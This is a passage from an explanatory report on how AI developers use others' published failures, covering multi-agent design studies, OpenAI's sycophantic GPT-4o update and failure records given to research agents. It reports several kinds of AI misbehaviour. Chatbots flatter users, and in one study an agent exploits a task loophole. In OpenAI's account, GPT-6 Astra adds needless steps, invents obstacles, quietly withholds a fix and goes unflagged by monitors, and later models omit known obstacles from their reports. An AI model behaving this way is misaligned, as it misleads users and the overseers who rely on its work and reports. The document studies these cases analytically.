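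This threshold is less certain than it looks. The 0.040 is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and neither is the 0.236 once the researchers account for the similarity of results on the same benchmark. They still call the threshold their most robust finding, but the coefficient they cite mainly shows that tasks a single agent does well are easier for every design. Their better evidence comes from the two added benchmarks, where the threshold correctly predicted whether the best team would beat a single agent in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, though each combination had only 20 tasks. WorkBench is a mild exception, since decentralized teams did slightly better there even though single agents already succeeded 63% of the time.

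The full equation also includes the model's general ability, the number of tools, and measurements such as how many extra turns a design needs. A developer can use it to calculate an expected score for each design and pick the one with the highest score. For a planning task with 4 tools and a single-agent success rate of 57%, Kim and colleagues recommend a single agent. For an analysis task with 5 tools and a single-agent success rate of 35%, they recommend a centralized team.

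The equation picked the best design for 87% of the configurations that the researchers held back from the fitting, compared with 54% for a rule based only on the model's ability and 20% for chance. It explained only about 37% of the variance in scores under cross-validation, but picking the best design requires only ranking the designs correctly, not predicting their scores accurately. For example, if the equation predicts 70% for a team and 60% for a single agent, and they score 40% and 30%, both predictions are 30 points too high but the team is still the right choice.

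Such a rule could save a competitor a lot of testing. A company with 20 kinds of task would need 100 tests to try all five designs on each. With the equation, it would need only 20 tests, to measure a single agent on each kind of task, and it would choose the best design for about 17 of the 20. This assumes that the 87% holds for the company's own tasks, which is doubtful. The held-back configurations came from the same six benchmarks as the rest, so Kim and Liu overstate the result by calling them "unseen tasks". Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the equation has trouble predicting scores on a benchmark it was not fitted to.

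Besides the rule, OpenAI and Anthropic learned which teams suited their own products, because six of the nine models Google tested were theirs. The researchers also published their code, prompts and the result of every test, so competitors can check for bugs that could have caused a mistaken negative result. They couldn't check DeepSeek's brief account of its failed methods this way.

Other developers have used the study as a guide. freeCodeCamp's *How to build optimal AI agents that actually work* uses it as the main source for a handbook on organizing agents, because companies were choosing their designs "almost by guessing."

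A limit can also suggest a new design. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had between 1 and 32 agents build web applications. Tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents and then rose, and the researchers attribute the rise to coordination. In response, they designed a team in which each agent has a fixed role, a coordinator assigns the work and agents send each other few direct messages. This team matched existing designs on quality and token use but took longer, so it is not yet a clear improvement.

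### Newer models and other kinds of task

Kim and colleagues tested their equation on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, which were released after the models they had fitted it to. On BrowseComp-Plus, the equation predicted that a hybrid team would do best with all three models, and it was wrong each time. It predicted a success rate of 56%, but the hybrid teams reached only 39% to 44%. It ranked a single agent second, but with both Gemini models a single agent did worst of the five designs, behind even the independent teams that had done so badly with older models.

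The simple 45% threshold held up better in this test than the full equation, so a competitor would have done better using the threshold. A single GPT-5.2 agent succeeded 45% of the time, and the best team improved on that by only 7%. The single Gemini agents succeeded 36% and 34% of the time, and their best teams improved on those rates by about 40%.

There is a plausible reason for such a threshold to exist, but not for it to be 45% everywhere. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) models a discussion in which each round turns a share a of the wrong agents right and a share b of the right agents wrong. A round lowers accuracy if it starts above a/(a + b). If a is 18% and b is 22%, the threshold is 45%, so accuracy that starts at 60% falls to 54% after one round, and accuracy that starts at 30% rises to 36%. If a new model were harder to mislead, so that b fell to 6%, the threshold would rise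 to 75%. The threshold therefore depends on the model and on how the agents talk to each other.

*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, October 2026) is the most direct test of the threshold. It tested customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company, with a language model playing the customer. Yang and Shi published their plan before running the experiment. In the team of agents, a lead agent talked to the customer, another handled the database and a third advised on company policy. The models included two from Google's study and several newer ones.

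The single agent won in all ten combinations of model and business where it clearly succeeded more than 45% of the time, as the rule predicts. In the two where it was clearly below 45%, the rule predicted that the team would win, but the team lost by 13 and 22 percentage points. Always choosing the single agent would have been right all 12 times. Yang and Shi had limited how many tokens the team could write. When they removed the limit, the team matched the single agent in one of the two cases, using 5.5 times as many tokens, and still lost the other by 10 points.

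This negative result about the rule may partly reflect a faulty implementation. The lead agent could not see the descriptions of the database tools, so the database agent carried out only 25% of its orders exactly as written, below the 90% minimum Yang and Shi had set. A repair raised the share to 72% in a small trial, but they did not repeat the main experiment with it. The results also depended on which model played the customer. In a borderline case where the team and the single agent had tied, the team gained 10 points when that model was changed.

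Two other studies support the broader finding that capable agents gain little from teamwork. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need for Autonomous ML Engineering?* (2026), a strong agent's results on machine-learning tasks did not improve significantly when researchers let it delegate work, ran three agents in parallel or let them message each other. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports that the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when two of them share the work. Diyi Yang, the senior author of that research, blames poor social skills rather than poor coding. If Yang is right, training could remove the weakness, and a rival that had given up on teams would need to reconsider them.

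Google's result on independent agents needs the most careful reading because its independent teams simply joined three answers together, while a common alternative is to have a model answer several times and take a vote. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reviewed nine studies and found that teams scored about 4 percentage points lower on average than baselines that used repeated answers or a matched budget. In one of the studies, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5% and a vote among five separate answers 74.7%. A competitor that dropped all independent work because of Google's result would lose a method that often beats debate and costs less.

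## OpenAI's account of why a ChatGPT update became sycophantic

DeepSeek and Google published "fails" verdicts on methods and designs that had performed poorly. In spring 2025, OpenAI published an "unsafe" verdict on a training recipe that had done well in trials but had made ChatGPT sycophantic, so that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI explained the mistake in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* in late April and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on May 2.

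OpenAI's account is about training a chat assistant, not a full agent design, so any lesson for agents is an inference. But developers also train agents with rewards, and could use customers' ratings in the same way.

### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models partly by reinforcement learning, scoring each answer on several rewards, such as whether it is correct, helpful and safe. The April update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included fresher data and changes to memory. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the primary reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

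OpenAI did not publish the weights of its rewards, but an example with invented numbers shows how this might happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.3 on expected user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight w, the totals are 0.8 + 0.3w and 0.6 + 0.9w, so training favors flattery once w exceeds one third. Two changes that each add 0.2 to w would look harmless when tested separately, but together they would push it past one third.

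Before the release, OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, and so did an A/B test that gave the new version to a small group of users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, reports that these users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the model was too eager to prolong conversations and to validate the user.

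OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, so the only evidence against the update was the testers' impression that it felt slightly off. The company released it because users in the trial had liked it, and later said the decision was "the wrong call."

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic, but OpenAI did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

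### How four rivals would read the verdict

OpenAI warns that the recipe produces flattery and reports that users in trials liked the result. Which of these matters to a rival depends on its aims and what it already knows.

A rival that shares OpenAI's safety standard can rule out adding a reward for user ratings and then relying on ordinary tests to catch any harm. It can still use the ratings in other ways, since OpenAI considers them useful and notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The rival can also copy OpenAI's remedies, such as testing for sycophancy before release and letting testers' doubts block a launch even when the A/B results are good.

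OpenAI's account could help competitors a great deal because the fault was so hard to find in advance. OpenAI discovered it by releasing the update in a product with 500 million weekly users. A competitor that heeds the warning avoids a public failure and protects its own users, which matters more than the computing time it saves.

A competitor that cares only about engagement would find this result attractive, since people returned more often in the trial. Two independent experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) support that reading. In one, 804 people read an AI's answer to an imaginary quarrel, and in the other, 800 people discussed a real quarrel with a chatbot. In both, people rated the flattering answers 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use the AI again. Flattery also made them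 surer that they were right and less willing to make amends.

These percentages may exaggerate what a company would gain from flattery. In the live experiment, one chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as justified, and the other had instructions to treat them as unjustified. A company choosing between a flattering model and a balanced one would probably see a smaller difference.

OpenAI's account would also be of little help to an imitator. It omits the size of the effect, the weights and the contribution of each change. Although the trial users liked the update, OpenAI's most vocal users hated it as soon as it came out, so an imitator would want something less obvious. ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated* covers a later version of the research by Cheng and colleagues, who found that making the tone more neutral while keeping the content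 the same made no difference. A company might therefore be able to drop the gushing language that users complained about and keep the approval.

A rival that already knew about the risk of sycophancy would learn little about training from OpenAI's account. It would mainly learn that a leading competitor had released a model without a test for sycophancy. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022, and a researcher had identified the risk a year earlier.

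A rival that doubts the report would run its own test before dropping or adopting the recipe. Anyone using ChatGPT that weekend could see the flattery, but the rival would have good reason to doubt the explanation, because OpenAI changed several things at once and reported no experiment that isolated the ratings. Its posts also don't make clear how new training on the ratings was. Willison (2025), an outside developer, was surprised that OpenAI had apparently never used them this way before, but OpenAI's first post describes learning from them as part of its normal training.

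Suppose the doubter sees a 50% chance that the ratings caused the flattery, and expects that OpenAI would blame them 80% of the time if they did and 40% of the time if they did not. After reading OpenAI's account, the doubter should raise that 50% estimate to 67%. This doesn't settle the matter, but it justifies checking for sycophancy before trying such a reward.

### What other developers did next

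Meta published a similar training method less than three weeks after OpenAI's second post. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers trained a model to predict which answers would earn a heart emoji from users of the Meta AI chatbot. They added that prediction as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (weighted 0.3), and tested the resulting models on live users.

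| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The model's tone became more cheerful, and its safety scores fell. It also learned to say goodbye needlessly, because users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. Users gave hearts to only about one answer in a thousand, so the 28% increase means about 28 more hearts per 100,000 answers. Han and colleagues did not measure sycophancy, so their results confirm that rewarding a model for users' positive reactions pleases users, but not that it makes the model agree with users' mistakes.

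Meta was probably not copying OpenAI. The paper does not mention the GPT-4o episode, and three weeks would have been a short time to label a million examples and compare the results with ten earlier versions of the chatbot. A competitor that wants to copy OpenAI's approach can find in the paper the weights and effect sizes that OpenAI left out. A competitor that doubts OpenAI's account could test it without much compute, since one round of training took one to two days on 256 GPUs, though it would need its own users' reactions to train on.

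xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, reported a similar combination of popularity and sycophancy that November. In xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), the launch announcement, the company stated that users preferred the new model to the old one 64.78% of the time. Its sycophancy rate had meanwhile risen from 7% to 19% when the model reasoned before answering and 23% when it did not, according to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025). The test, which Anthropic had published, measures how often a model accepts a wrong answer that the user suggests.

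The rate rose even though xAI had trained the model to be less sycophantic. Neither document mentions OpenAI's update, and xAI had used AI models to judge style and personality, whereas OpenAI had used thumbs-up ratings. If training with AI judges caused the rise, a rival that thought OpenAI's explanation applied only to user ratings would have ruled out too few designs. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, from 2026, gives a rate of 0.04%, but this comes from an internal test, so it is not comparable with the earlier figures.

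OpenAI made the most direct use of its own findings. It scored GPT-5's answers for sycophancy and used the score as a training reward, according to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On prompts chosen to resemble real conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early tests with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an outside audit of more than 1,000 conversation turns, found that GPT-5 reinforced delusions less than GPT-4o but was still sycophantic and rarely challenged the user.

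Publication also influenced how researchers test models. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) cites OpenAI's withdrawal of the update as evidence that better tests were needed, because earlier ones covered only single exchanges about facts. The paper tests 17 models from six families in longer conversations. Any developer can use such a test, including one that never considered OpenAI's recipe.

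### Sycophancy across companies in 2025 and 2026

Between March and August 2025, Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models from several companies and found that they approved of users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They also gave the models posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum had blamed the person asking, the models took that person's side 51% of the time on average.

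In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) used posts from the same forum to measure how often a model validated the user, softened its criticism, accepted the user's version of events, or sided with both parties when each described the same quarrel. They tested each company's consumer chatbot and its API, which developers use to access a model from their own software.

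| Model | Sycophancy in the consumer chatbot | Sycophancy through the API |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |

ChatGPT scored highest for sycophancy in the consumer test, although OpenAI had published the warning and trained against the problem. But validating people or criticizing them gently can be ordinary kindness, so these rates do not measure harm directly. The ranking also depends on the test. Klem and Peters note that Gemini was the most sycophantic model in one earlier benchmark and the least sycophantic in the one they adapted.

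The gap between chatbots and APIs makes these rates even harder to trace to a training recipe. Companies add their own instructions and other features to consumer chatbots, and Klem and Peters could not tell which of these caused the gap. The measurements therefore cannot show whether OpenAI's account led rivals to avoid its recipe or to copy it. They do show that sycophancy remained common across the industry, much as experts predicted when they told Fortune (2025) that there was no easy fix.

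### Publishing the warning without the recipe

Publishing such an account can help rivals avoid harming their own users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to the hospital and three died. The withdrawn update was in use for only a few days, so it cannot explain all of these cases, but they show how serious the harm can be when a chatbot validates whatever a vulnerable person says.

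The argument against publishing the account is that a company might copy the part of the update that made people come back. If repeating the mistake by accident and copying it deliberately do equal harm, publishing is worthwhile as long as it deters more developers than it attracts. Nobody has counted either group. The account probably attracted few, because the idea of training on users' reactions was already familiar. Han and colleagues trace that idea to recommendation systems, which have long learned from clicks and likes.

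OpenAI could not have kept the flattery secret, because users had already noticed it, but it could have withheld the cause and the trial results. Leaving out the results would have removed the main lesson for a careful developer, which is that users may like a model that is bad for them. A developer that didn't know the update had passed OpenAI's A/B test might trust its own A/B test to catch the same fault.

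The weights and effect sizes are easier to leave out because an imitator needs them more than a careful developer does, although the developer could use them to judge how much weight on ratings is safe. OpenAI described the cause and the misleading tests without these numbers, so its account conveyed most of the warning while giving imitators little help in reproducing the sycophancy.

Companies can be drawn to a popular but unsafe design even if nobody publishes it. In October 2025, two months after OpenAI released the less sycophantic GPT-5, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" over competition. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Turley told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

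## AI research agents that are given records of failure

An AI research agent proposes an experiment, writes the code, runs it and uses the result to decide what to try next. Before every experiment, it can read a thousand accounts of earlier failures, which at 300 tokens each would be about as long as two or three novels. OpenAI wrote its posts on sycophancy for people, who would not read that much before planning an experiment.

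Agents need records of failure because the papers they learn from contain few failures. Chauhan (2026) roughly estimates in *Dead Science Walking* that psychology papers present 92% of their hypotheses as successful, although only about 36% of a sample of 100 studies held up when other researchers repeated them. An agent that relies on such papers may propose an idea that has already failed. Chauhan's example is ego depletion, the theory that self-control runs out with use. A large test across many laboratories found little support for it.

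Competitors' agents may also run into the same dead ends. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, points out that agents built on similar models are likely to follow the same lines of research. This would make each company's failures more useful to the others, which might otherwise run the same experiments.

### Writing failures down for an agent

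Wang (2026), in *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch*, tested a system in which one agent attempts a task and a separate curator agent writes up each failure. The curator works from the code, output and notes that the first agent left behind, so it does not have to accept that agent's own view that it nearly succeeded. Each record describes what the agent tried, what happened, why it failed and what to try instead. The curator must also classify the failure by choosing from fixed lists:

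| Field | What the curator chooses |
|---|---|
| Layer | Whether the fault lay in the code, in communication or in the method itself |
| Scope | Whether the failure applies to this attempt, to certain conditions or generally |
| Degree | How firm the result is, for example contradicted, partial or inconclusive |
| Action | Whether to retry, change the method, narrow the claim or abandon the approach |
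| Risk | How much harm ignoring the record could do, up to false progress |

The first two fields help separate bugs from bad ideas. If the curator blames the code and limits the failure to one attempt, the design might still work, but if it blames the method and calls the failure general, it issues a class verdict. Wang reports no test of how often the curator chose correctly.

The research agent has to mark each record as adopted or rejected, and give a reason, before its next experiment. Without such a rule, agents often ignore records, as Amazon found when its agents ran more than 220 experiments on book recommendations over twelve weeks. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents' instructions said training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) did not work, and added "do not re-test". The agents still tested it at least six times,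 arguing that circumstances had changed.

In the Amazon system whose experiments took 9 to 19 hours each, the agents used about five of some 60 experiments to repeat failures they had already recorded. Repeating a failed experiment can be justified, because negative results go out of date. Wang's rule allows it but requires the agent to give a reason that a person can check.

### Two extra tasks out of 38

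Wang first tested the records on ScienceAgentBench, a set of programming tasks taken from scientific papers. The test used the 38 tasks whose answers a program can check, and the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| What the agent received | Tasks solved | Length of that material (tokens) | Total tokens per task (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, first attempt | 12 (31.6%) | None | Not reported |
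| Nothing, fresh attempt | 12 (31.6%) | None | Not reported |
| One record of one failure | 14 (36.8%) | 296 | 53,000 |
| Code and output from earlier attempts, over three rounds | 17 (44.7%) | 1,109 | 56,000 |
| One record of three failures | 18 (47.4%) | 795 | 101,000 |

The rise from 31.6% to 36.8% therefore amounts to two tasks. Even if those were the only two tasks whose outcome changed, both would change in the records' favor by luck a quarter of the time. The agent given the record of three failures succeeded on one more task than the agent given the raw code and output, but it had four attempts rather than three. Wang emphasizes that the records are shorter than the raw material, which saves tokens each time an agent rereads them. But writing the records also takes tokens, and the most successful method used nearly twice as many in total as the method that used the raw material.

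One task shows how a record of failures can help. The agent had to predict one person's brain signals from another's, and three times it tried to train a neural network and ran out of time. It changed the network's size and the training schedule, but not the general approach. The curator noted that all three attempts were too slow for a CPU and recommended simple linear regression, which passed. This in effect ruled out the whole class of approaches, but because the curator also named a replacement, the experiment cannot show whether ruling out the class would have been enough.

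### Failure records against success records

Wang's second experiment used equations for waves carried by a current. Physicists had introduced these equations only recently, so the agents could not look up a standard way to simulate them. Earlier experiments by agents had produced 43 records of failure and 15 of success. New agents then worked on three more problems, with up to three rounds of experiments for each. Wang also tried the records on a related system of equations with a different kind of wave.

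| Problems | Records the agents received | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| First system | None | 0 of 3 |
| First system | Successes only | 1 of 3 |
| First system | Failures only | 3 of 3 |
| First system | Successes and failures | 3 of 3 |
| Second system | None | 0 of 4 |
| Second system | From the first system | 2 of 4 |
| Second system | From the second system | 3 of 4 |
| Second system | From both systems | 3 of 4 |

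According to Wang, records of failure have an advantage because simulation methods don't always carry over from one problem to another. A method that works on simple waves may break down when the waves interact with a current. Records of failure show an agent where a method stops working, whereas records of success encourage the agent to reuse it.

The records of failure also contained successes. One problem involved a steep front of water, which makes a simulation unstable unless the agent adds some artificial smoothing. According to one failure record, the amount that suits gentle waves was far too little for a steep front, but 0.05 had worked. The agent noted that this number came from exactly the same starting front. Wang acknowledges that without it, the agent would have known what to avoid but not what to use instead. There were also almost three times as many failure records as success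 records. The score of three to one is therefore not a fair measure of the value of information about failures alone, and a competitor that obtained these records would also learn some working settings.

Records from one system can mislead an agent working on another. The 30 records from the first system, 20 of them failures, helped the agent with two problems on the second system but misled it on a third. The misleading information was about a success, and it led the agent to choose a type of method that had worked on the first system but made errors grow on the second. Adding these records to the second system's own did not raise the score, and the agent with both sets missed a problem that it had solved with the first system's records alone.

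### The histories built from METR's runs

Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Human-Written Paper*, propose replacing the research paper with a package of files, written for AI agents, that includes the dead ends. To estimate what dead ends cost, they analyzed 24,008 runs by 21 models, collected by METR, an organization that tests AI models. Runs that fell short of a task's reference score used 59.2% of the tokens and 90.2% of the money.

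The paper's main text presents these figures as results for RE-Bench, a set of seven AI research tasks, but its appendix shows that they cover 228 tasks of many kinds. On RE-Bench, 73.4% of runs fell short. Some of these runs did not explore dead ends. Runs that rediscovered solutions other agents had already found used 14.4% of all tokens, and runs that made no measurable improvement used 44.8%.

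Failure records could save only part of this expense. Agents nearly always succeed at the easiest tasks, which are also cheap, so hard tasks would take most of the money regardless of what the agents knew. An agent that avoids every recorded failure may still fail at a hard task in a new way.

Liu and colleagues directly tested the benefit of failure records on five of the RE-Bench tasks. Both agents in each comparison ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, started from the official solution and had eight hours and $50 to improve on it. One received a write-up in the style of a published paper, and the other received the same technical content plus a history of earlier attempts.

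To build each history, an AI agent read every earlier run in full and extracted its approach, score and lessons. A coordinating agent then merged duplicates and turned the lessons into rules of thumb, each with a note of its source. For one task, the package that included the history of 19 earlier runs was 5,887 lines long, while the write-up was 134. Agents given such packages scored 81% on 35 questions about failed approaches and similar matters, while agents given only the write-up and official code scored 16%.

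Liu and colleagues removed every attempt that had beaten the official solution so that the agent could not copy one. This left only failures and partial successes in the histories.

| Task | Agent with the better final score | What the history did |
|---|---|---|
| Getting a weak model to write programs in the language Rust | With history | Suggested a strategy after 9 minutes that the other agent found after 395 |
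| Training a chatbot by reinforcement learning | With history | Supplied the remedy for a fault that spoiled training |
| Repairing a language model with scrambled data | With history | Listed a dead end that the other agent tried twice |
| Speeding up a calculation on a graphics chip | Without history | Kept the agent on a recommended design |
| Training a language model with few permitted operations | Without history | Led the agent to test one listed alternative after another |

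An agent that gained nothing from its history would still win at least three of five such contests half the time, and each agent ran only once per task. The detailed logs are more informative than the score, and show that the agent with the history made a useful first move sooner in all five tasks.

The repair task is the clearest example of pruning. The agent without the history tried to work out how the data had been scrambled, got an obviously wrong answer and gave up. More than five hours later it tried the same idea again. The agent with the history never tried it, because the history listed it as a dead end. But after three hours the two agents had almost identical scores, so avoiding the first attempt had not given the agent with the history much of a lead.

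The Rust result is more doubtful. The agents were supposed to get an old model, GPT-3.5, to write programs for 165 test problems. One earlier run had written answers by hand for problems it recognized, and the history included a recommendation to use this strategy, although the run had scored below the reference. After four and a half hours, the agent that followed this advice had solved 78 problems and its competitor 39. Writing the answers by hand looks more like a way around the task than a better way of doing it, so agents can evidently learn loopholes as well as lessons from a record of failures.

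### How a history can hold an agent back

In the graphics-chip task, the agent without the history noticed that the input numbers were small enough to store in 8 bits each. It compressed them and redesigned the calculation, which cut the data the chip had to move from about 2 gigabytes to 0.5. The agent with the history briefly considered the same compression but never tried it, and kept working on a design recommended in the history.

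In the restricted language-model task, the agent without the history chose one design early and improved it for the full eight hours. The agent with the history trained several designs that the history mentioned, but none beat the simple one the agent already had. Those suggestions came from earlier models and no longer suited the newer one.

In both tasks the history did harm mainly through its suggestions. Skipping a design that a mistaken negative result had ruled out was not why the agent lost. But the history made the best recorded result look like a limit, and in the graphics-chip task the agent spent time confirming that limit when it could have looked beyond it. Because the researchers had removed every attempt that beat the official solution, any proof that the limit was false would have been missing from the history. A competitor that obtained only another company's failures could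 make the same mistake.

With the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent with the history won both of these tasks. In the language-model task, where a lower score is better, the results reversed:

| Model | Score with history | Score without history |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.02 | 0.69 |

With the history, the newer model did worse than the older one. Liu and colleagues think the older model could not test all the suggestions, so it concentrated on the most promising design, while the newer one was capable enough to try them all and spread its effort too thin. They conclude that a history helps an agent most when the agent could not have discovered its contents alone. If so, a company with a weaker model would gain more from learning about a leader's failures than a company with an equally strong one. Liu and colleagues suggest labeling each record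 with the model that produced it, so that later agents can give old conclusions less weight.

### A market for failures

Neither Wang nor Liu and colleagues tested whether failure records help a competing company. Wang's agents shared the records of a single research project. Liu and colleagues used runs from another organization, METR, but they had the complete transcripts, and METR was not competing with them. A competitor would more often get a rumor or a short summary, with no logs to check, so the experiments probably overstate what it would gain.

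Companies that hide dead ends to keep their rivals busy, as in drug development, might disclose them for a price. But a buyer who has seen the information no longer needs to pay for it. This problem is called Arrow's information paradox, and it is why Akcigit and Liu's scheme relied on a mediator.

Negative results are particularly hard to sell because the headline often contains most of the value. If a laboratory advertises that a certain molecule failed as a catalyst, any agent that reads the advertisement can drop the molecule without paying. Charging for the details, which Tomašev and colleagues also consider, would not help much if buyers don't need them.

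Their alternative is a registry based on hashes. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a piece of data. The same data always produce the same code, but nobody can run the calculation backward to recover the data. The registry would work in four steps:

1. Each institution publishes a hash of the settings of every experiment it runs, whether or not the experiment succeeds.
2. An agent that is planning an experiment hashes its own settings in the same way and looks for a match.
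3. A match tells the agent that someone has already run the experiment, but not how it turned out.
4. The agent can then place part of its budget in escrow, where an automatic contract holds the money, to unlock the data.

The buyer thus learns that the information is relevant before paying, without learning the result. The seller earns something from work that led nowhere.

Hashes match only if the data are identical, so changing a learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0011 produces an entirely different hash. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want institutions to describe experiments in a shared vocabulary, with AI models translating older records into it. For agent designs, these descriptions would have to ignore small differences, or two companies' records would almost never match.

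But broad descriptions are easy to guess. A rival could instantly hash all 1,024 designs from the earlier five-choice example and see which ones other companies had tried.

A match could also reveal the result. If a company tested a promising design a year ago and has released nothing like it, the design probably failed. A rival could infer this without paying, just as a firm in Akcigit and Liu's model learns from a competitor's silence. The registry would protect results best when experiments are recent or when companies hide successes for as long as they hide failures.

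### Deposits against false failures

Paying for records of failures gives people a reason to produce failures on purpose. A company could run pointless experiments that it expects others to look up, then collect the fees. It could also register a false failure to steer a rival away from a good design. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that sellers put down a deposit proportional to their fee and lose it if an audit shows they invented the result or produced it only for the fees.

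Such a deposit would deter fraud aimed at collecting fees better than it would deter sabotage. Suppose the fee is $1,000 and the deposit is $5,000. A company that stands to gain $1 million by keeping a rival away from a design would risk the $5,000. It could even lower its fee, which would reduce the deposit and attract more readers. A deposit based on the harm a false result could do would be a stronger deterrent. But that harm is hard to estimate, and Tomašev and colleagues already worry that deposits favor institutions rich enough to leave money locked up.

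Auditors would also have to tell fraud from honest error. A contaminated sample or a faulty instrument can produce a mistaken negative result, as the boron in Bothe's graphite did. Tomašev and colleagues propose paying extra only for results that come with a full account of the conditions, and lowering the price as a result goes out of date. They also want some experiments repeated, although every repeat reduces the saving that makes the records worth buying. Nobody has tested the proposed market.

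### When an AI agent invents the failure

A seller acting in good faith can still pass on a false failure if an AI agent ran the experiment, partly because agents may give up on ideas too easily. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of access to Claude Opus 4.8 for each. The agents proposed hypotheses much like those of the papers' authors, but rejected them after tests on small or artificial data sets and presented these weak negative results as real findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours, and the authors rejected both resulting papers.

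OpenAI's November 2026 report *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* described a more troubling cause. OpenAI's researchers had noticed that GPT-6 Astra was adding needless preliminary steps to their safety work and abandoning solutions that worked. The model also reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had created itself, according to passages the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. In most of these sessions, the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to hold back, and OpenAI's monitoring systems did not flag the behavior as misaligned.

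OpenAI confirmed the pattern with pairs of programming tasks. According to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, the code in each pair was technically the same, and only the names, comments and documentation differed, presenting the work as either safety research or research to make AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and 16% in the capability version. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on both.

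The gap fell from 6 percentage points to 0.75 when OpenAI excluded every attempt in which the model's reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. Instructions to be careful made the gap 50% larger. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically trying to obstruct safety research, and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. In one case, Astra withheld a repair that might have helped an experiment on evading monitors, without telling the researchers.

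For anyone who uses the resulting records, the error matters more than the motive. OpenAI warned that researchers could wrongly conclude that a method does not work. Suppose a developer thinks a method has a 50% chance of being sound, and its agent gets sound methods to work 80% of the time and unsound ones never. After a failure, the developer should lower its estimate to about 17%. If the agent covertly underperforms by the same proportion as in OpenAI's test, it gets sound methods to work only 50% of the time, and the estimate should fall only to 33%. A developer that does not know about the underperformance will still lower its estimate to 17%, about half of what it should be.

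Such errors in the records would make methods for monitoring and controlling AI look less promising than they are, but would have little effect on conclusions about other designs. Companies that bought or copied the records would inherit this bias.

A separate curator like Wang's might not catch an invented obstacle, because the obstacle may look real in the code and output that the first agent left behind and the curator reads. A deposit would not prevent the error either, because the seller believes the result.

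Newer models have a different fault that also damages records. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports, as thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Records written by such models could omit real failures as well as include ones that never happened.

The most direct way to check whether a recorded failure is real is to rerun the experiment with another model. One OpenAI researcher's project on sabotage by AI models made no progress for days with Astra, then advanced quickly with a different model. A buyer that reran every failed experiment would lose the savings it had paid for. Rerunning a random sample would cost much less and show roughly how many of the seller's recorded failures are real.

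## Keeping failures secret

A company can keep its failures secret instead of selling them. Several AI research groups have adopted rules for doing so, some because they feared helping others build dangerous AI, and one because it wanted to stop helping its competitors.

### Groups that chose secrecy

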